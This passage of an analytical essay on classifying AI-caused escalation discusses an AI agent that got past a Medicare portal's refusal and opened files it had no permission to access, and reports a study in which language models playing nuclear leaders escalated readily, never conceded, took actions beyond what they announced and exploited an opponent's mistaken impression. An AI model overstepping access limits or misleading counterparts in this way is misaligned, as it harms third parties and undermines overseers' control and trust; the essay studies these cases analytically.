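Suppose a patrol leader has orders to count the enemy's tanks but not to cross the border. He cannot see the tanks from his own side, so he crosses. Like the Medicare agent, he serves his superiors' purpose by means they did not want. If the crossing escalates the conflict, the escalation is accidental, because he had no authority to order it. If an AI agent escalates a conflict in the same way, that escalation is also accidental.

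However, the patrol leader knowingly disobeyed his orders, while an agent may have had no order to disobey. The portal refused the Medicare agent's request, but a website's refusal is more like a barrier than an order from a superior. Whether a trained system stops at such a barrier depends on what its training rewarded.

The agent is perhaps more like a patrol whose commander promotes whoever brings back the best information and never asks how they got it. He has not told anyone to cross the border, but he has made a crossing likely. He has accepted that risk if he realises this and carries on, but if it never occurred to him, he is negligent and the crossing is an accident.

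Armies punish disobedient soldiers to deter others. Punishing a program achieves nothing unless it changes the program's behaviour, and engineers can change that directly by retraining it. They can then give the correction to every copy, which no army can do with its soldiers. But the copies also share the original fault, so a thousand copies of one agent will tend to do the same thing in the same situation, whereas one patrol leader's disobedience reveals little about the other patrols.

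### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A court can ask the patrol leader why he crossed the border. Language models can also write out reasons for what they do, and Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, collected about 780,000 words of such reasoning. He had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. (In earlier work, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler scenarios.)

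On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and picked an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

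The models escalated readily. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. This figure may overstate how often they used nuclear weapons, because two of the higher levels are threats or preparations rather than attacks. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

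GPT-5.2 escalated further when it had a deadline. In open-ended games, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it typically went at least as far as threatening the enemy's cities, and it won six games out of eight. Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, had made GPT-5.2 reluctant but not unwilling to escalate, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. An official who had tested the model only in open-ended games would have badly underestimated how far it would escalate with a deadline.

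Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model picked an action at a nuclear level, the simulation had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three levels higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action had changed learned that the change was an accident.

The records include both what a model picked and what the simulation carried out, so Payne could tell choices from accidents. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini picked it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 picked a final nuclear warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war.

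Even with complete records, it is easy to confuse what a model chose with what resulted. Several of the paper's footnotes contradict the main text by stating that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. A table of the thresholds each model crossed also counts outcomes instead of choices, so it lists GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out war in 14% of its games.

The models had less information about their opponents and mistook accidents for deliberate aggression. There were 46 accidents across 18 games, and no model ever told its opponent that one was unintended, although it was prompted to consider doing so. One Gemini player wrote that it would use its opponent's mistaken impression of it to secure its territorial gains, the opposite of what Schelling had recommended.

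Payne's method for separating choices from accidents works because each model plays a national leader with the authority to order an attack. Outside a game, a model would usually have no such authority. If a military computer launched missiles that no minister had ordered, Payne's method would classify the launch as the machine's choice, but for the government it would be an accident.

The games are limited evidence about real crises. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to give robust statistical confidence in every finding, and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines also came with different stories, so the effect of the deadlines themselves is hard to isolate. In one story, players read that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Under the rules, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory,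 so a model that escalated may just have been playing the game well. Payne adds that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

### Whether stated reasoning shows intention

Payne asks whether the models' written reasons shaped their choices or merely accompanied them. Each model wrote its assessment and forecast first, and could refer to that text when it picked an action. Claude's reasons also matched its behaviour. It wrote that threatening the enemy's cities showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons", and it never chose all-out war in 14 games. GPT-5.2's choices are harder to explain by its written reasons, because in open-ended games it accurately described its worsening position but kept choosing restraint.

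Reasons written down before a choice did not necessarily cause it, since the same training may have produced both the reasons and the choice. A better test, which Payne's study does not include, would be to change the written reasons, keep everything else the same and check whether the choice changes.

The models' announcements to their opponents were even less reliable. At the higher levels of escalation, 60% of Claude's actions went further than it had announced. In one game GPT-5.2 announced a series of tactical strikes and chose that action, but the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Anyone comparing the announcement with the result would have concluded that GPT-5.2 had lied.

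Whether a machine can intend anything depends partly on what intention requires. In a weak sense, a system intends a result if it chooses actions that lead to it and tries another action when one fails. The Medicare agent probably qualifies, since it was refused access and got in anyway. If intention also requires understanding what one is doing, or being able to answer for it, then neither the agent's behaviour nor a page of written reasoning can establish it.

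Whether a machine intended a step does not affect how the escalation is classified. The shot at Lexington was accidental escalation even if the man who fired it wanted a battle, and a machine's intention could hardly count for more than his. Intention does matter for prevention, because a system that looks for another way to reach its goal when one fails may not stop when its engineers block the one it used last time.

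### How a rival would have classified the breach

Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He treated the breach as a company's failure and did not accuse the United States, an ally, of ordering it. A government in a military crisis with the United States might have reacted very differently to the same breach.

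Its investigators would have seen a request, a refusal and then a successful entry. Getting past a refusal looks intentional, whereas a missile landing in an empty field looks like a mistake. The portal's contents would support a more innocent explanation, since few spies want aggregated medical statistics. But a spy might start with a minor portal in the hope of reaching something more valuable.

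The delay would have made matters worse. India took 48 hours to confirm that it had fired a missile into Pakistan, whereas OpenAI told Australia about the breach after 84 days. Australia's own systems had not detected it. A rival with better monitoring might have found the breach in June, before OpenAI knew about it, and would have had nobody to explain it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show Canberra was worried even with an explanation from the company.

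The rival would therefore probably have called the breach deliberate and suspected the American government of ordering it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) imagines a more violent version of this mistake during a war over Taiwan. An AI system on an American warship mistakes a swarm of Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and destroys several Chinese assets. China's AI systems classify the strike as deliberate and recommend retaliation, including a limited nuclear demonstration. The retaliation goes ahead before the people in charge fully understand the situation.

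The American strike in this scenario is accidental escalation for the same reason that the Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner was. Payne's games are slightly better evidence of such misreadings than a fictional story, because the models in them did treat accidents as deliberate moves.

### Provocation that nobody intended

If the rival retaliated against the United States, the result might be catalytic escalation. A private company outside the American chain of command is a third party, and the two governments would be fighting over something its agent had done. If the American military had been running the agent, there would be no third party, and the breach would be an accidental step by the United States. If a company had been running the agent under a military contract, the escalation could be catalytic or accidental, depending on who had authority over the agent.

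It is less clear whether the third party must act deliberately. In his earlier article on catalytic war, Johnson describes a chain of events that starts with "the deliberate action of a non-state or third-party actor". *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) gives an example in which a third party disguises a cyber operation against a state's nuclear command system, and the victim mistakes it for the start of an adversary's pre-emptive strike. Johnson calls the resulting escalation catalytic, although he says the third party triggered it accidentally. However, somebody ordered the cyber operation, while the Medicare agent opened the files without being ordered to.

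"Catalytic" is still a reasonable name for a conflict that such an agent provokes. The two governments are responding to something a third party's machine did, and it would help them to find out whose machine it was. The third party is the company or government that runs the machine, since the machine is no more a third party than a stray missile would be. The operator's step was accidental.

### Accident, oversight or accepted risk

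"Accidental" is the natural word for a step that a machine has learned to take but the decision-maker did not intend. Johnson's article on catalytic war concludes that AI is creating new pathways to "accidental nuclear confrontation". Accidental escalation requires an unintended event, but the event need not be random. A trained system may do the same unintended thing every time the same conditions arise, just as a faulty switch can fail every time someone presses it.

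Johnson's later article builds on Posen's work and links AI to inadvertent escalation instead. For example, a navy might use AI to find and follow an enemy's missile submarines and consider this ordinary surveillance, while the enemy might think the navy was preparing to destroy its nuclear deterrent.

Johnson also expects AI to speed up fighting and overload leaders with information, some of it false, making it harder for them to judge how the other side will see an action. AI may add new rungs to the escalation ladder, so that rivals disagree about which rung they are on. He acknowledges that AI could also reduce the danger, for instance by helping warning systems avoid false alarms.

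This is a good account of what can go wrong when leaders use AI on purpose. It covers a trained ship that hits the target its admiral wanted when he hasn't noticed that the strike crosses a threshold. But it does not cover the sinking of the refugee boat, because nobody in authority intended it. The sinking could be inadvertent only if the machine were the decision-maker and intended to sink the boat without recognising what this would mean to others. Johnson's argument doesn't require so strong a claim about the machine. He also accepts that one chain of escalation can involve several categories.

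Another approach is to call every learned step deliberate, based only on the decision to deploy the machine. The argument, as reconstructed here, is that anyone who deploys a trained system knows that training can produce behaviour nobody foresaw, but deploys it anyway for its speed or skill. On this view, they have chosen whatever it does, including crossing any threshold.

That goes too far, as it did with written rules, because the person may never have considered that particular possibility. With a trained system, he may have only a vague idea of what could happen. The argument is more persuasive if its conclusion is only that he accepted a risk. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, connects brinkmanship with AI-enabled weapons, which he expects to reduce human control. A government that sent poorly understood weapons into a crisis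 to frighten its rival would have accepted the risk of an attack it did not order, even if it could not predict the details.

Most people who deploy trained systems are not trying to frighten anyone, so the classification depends on what the deployers knew beforehand. Suppose an official reads in a test report that an agent sometimes gets past access restrictions. If he realises that the agent might get past a foreign government's restrictions, and that the government might take this seriously, he has considered the kind of event that happened in Australia, even if he has never heard of Medicare.

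It is unclear what OpenAI's managers expected in June. But according to Cyprus Mail, the Medicare breach was one of several recent cases in which AI agents entered systems they were not supposed to enter. If an official has considered those cases and deploys a similar agent without further safeguards, the next breach would be an accepted risk rather than an accident, even if the machine has not changed.

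### The case for a fifth category

Johnson's article on catalytic war also asks whether existing ideas of accidental and inadvertent nuclear escalation are still relevant in an age of AI. The best candidates for a new category are learned steps that nobody intended. The case for one, again a reconstruction, might run as follows:

1. These steps have a different cause from other accidents, because no equipment has broken, nobody has made a slip and nobody has disobeyed.
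2. They need different remedies.
3. Investigators need different evidence to explain them.
4. Strategists should put steps in separate categories if they differ enough in cause, remedy and evidence.

If all four premises are true and the differences are large enough, these steps need a category of their own.

The premise about cause holds in some cases. When the trained ship follows a submarine across a border, it is not broken, and nobody has misread a map or defied an order. The engineers may have made a mistake in the scoring, but a faulty switch may also result from an engineer's mistake. However, accidental escalation already includes both faulty switches and mutinous officers, which have little in common except that the person with authority did not intend the result. The trained ship shares this feature, because the admiral did not intend it to cross the border.

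To correct a machine's learned behaviour, engineers may have to change what the training rewards, test the system in unfamiliar conditions and limit what it can access. These measures differ from a repair or a court martial, but they resemble the reliable machinery, training and firm control that militaries already use to prevent accidents. They also differ from a repair no more than a court martial does.

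A larger difference might be in how machines respond to deterrence. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the actions at nuclear levels. If real machines were as hard to deter, an enemy would need another way to influence them. But those games rewarded escalation, and the study had no human players for comparison. A threat might also persuade a government to withdraw its machine, even if the machine itself did not respond.

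Evidence is the strongest part of the case. Investigators have no written rule to read and no officer to question, and the reasons a model outputs may not explain what it did. But if the navy has kept the exact version of the program and a record of what its sensors detected, investigators can rerun the encounter with the refugee boat, changing one detail at a time, until they discover that the lights made the difference. They could not do this with an officer. A rival government would not have the program or the record, so it would still have to guess why the machine acted as it did.

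These experiments would explain why the ship fired, which would help more with preventing another sinking than with classifying this one. Classification depends on what the admiral intended or recognised. To learn that, an analyst would need his orders, the test reports and the minutes of his meetings, just as if the ship had followed a written rule.

RAND distinguished its three mechanisms partly because each needs a different kind of management, which gives some support to the principle that different causes, remedies and evidence call for separate categories. But applying that principle strictly would also put malfunctions and mutinies in separate categories, bringing the total to more than five.

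A fifth category would also overlap with the others. "Learned" describes how a machine came to behave as it does, whereas the other labels for a single step describe what the decision-maker had in mind. If a trained ship hits the warship its admiral wanted to hit, the escalation can be deliberate, or inadvertent if he overlooked a threshold. If it sinks a refugee boat, that may be an accident or an accepted risk. Analysts can more usefully classify the step under an existing label and note separately that the behaviour was learned, much as they can call a chain catalytic and still classify each step in it.

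A separate category could also give governments an excuse. If a government's trained drones sank a ship, it could blame the machines, and its enemy would have trouble proving otherwise. Governments can already misuse the word "accident" this way, but asking what officials knew when they deployed the drones at least keeps attention on the people who could have prevented the sinking.

The case for a fifth category is strongest when a government gives a trained system as much freedom as it might give an officer. An officer who shells an outpost under permission to shell any outpost at his own discretion is the decision-maker. If a trained system with the same permission does so, nobody at the battery made the decision, and the analyst has to look to the ministers, who may have accepted the risk of such a bombardment without ever considering this one.

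That classification is correct, but it doesn't record why the system fired on the outpost. The system may have selected the outpost after processing reports of an attack, or a fault may have fired a shell without the system selecting that target. The ministers could have accepted the risk of either, but the engineers would have to fix different things. An analyst could use Payne's distinction between a model's choices and its accidents to record what the machine selected beneath what the ministers intended and recognised, without treating the machine as a member of the government.
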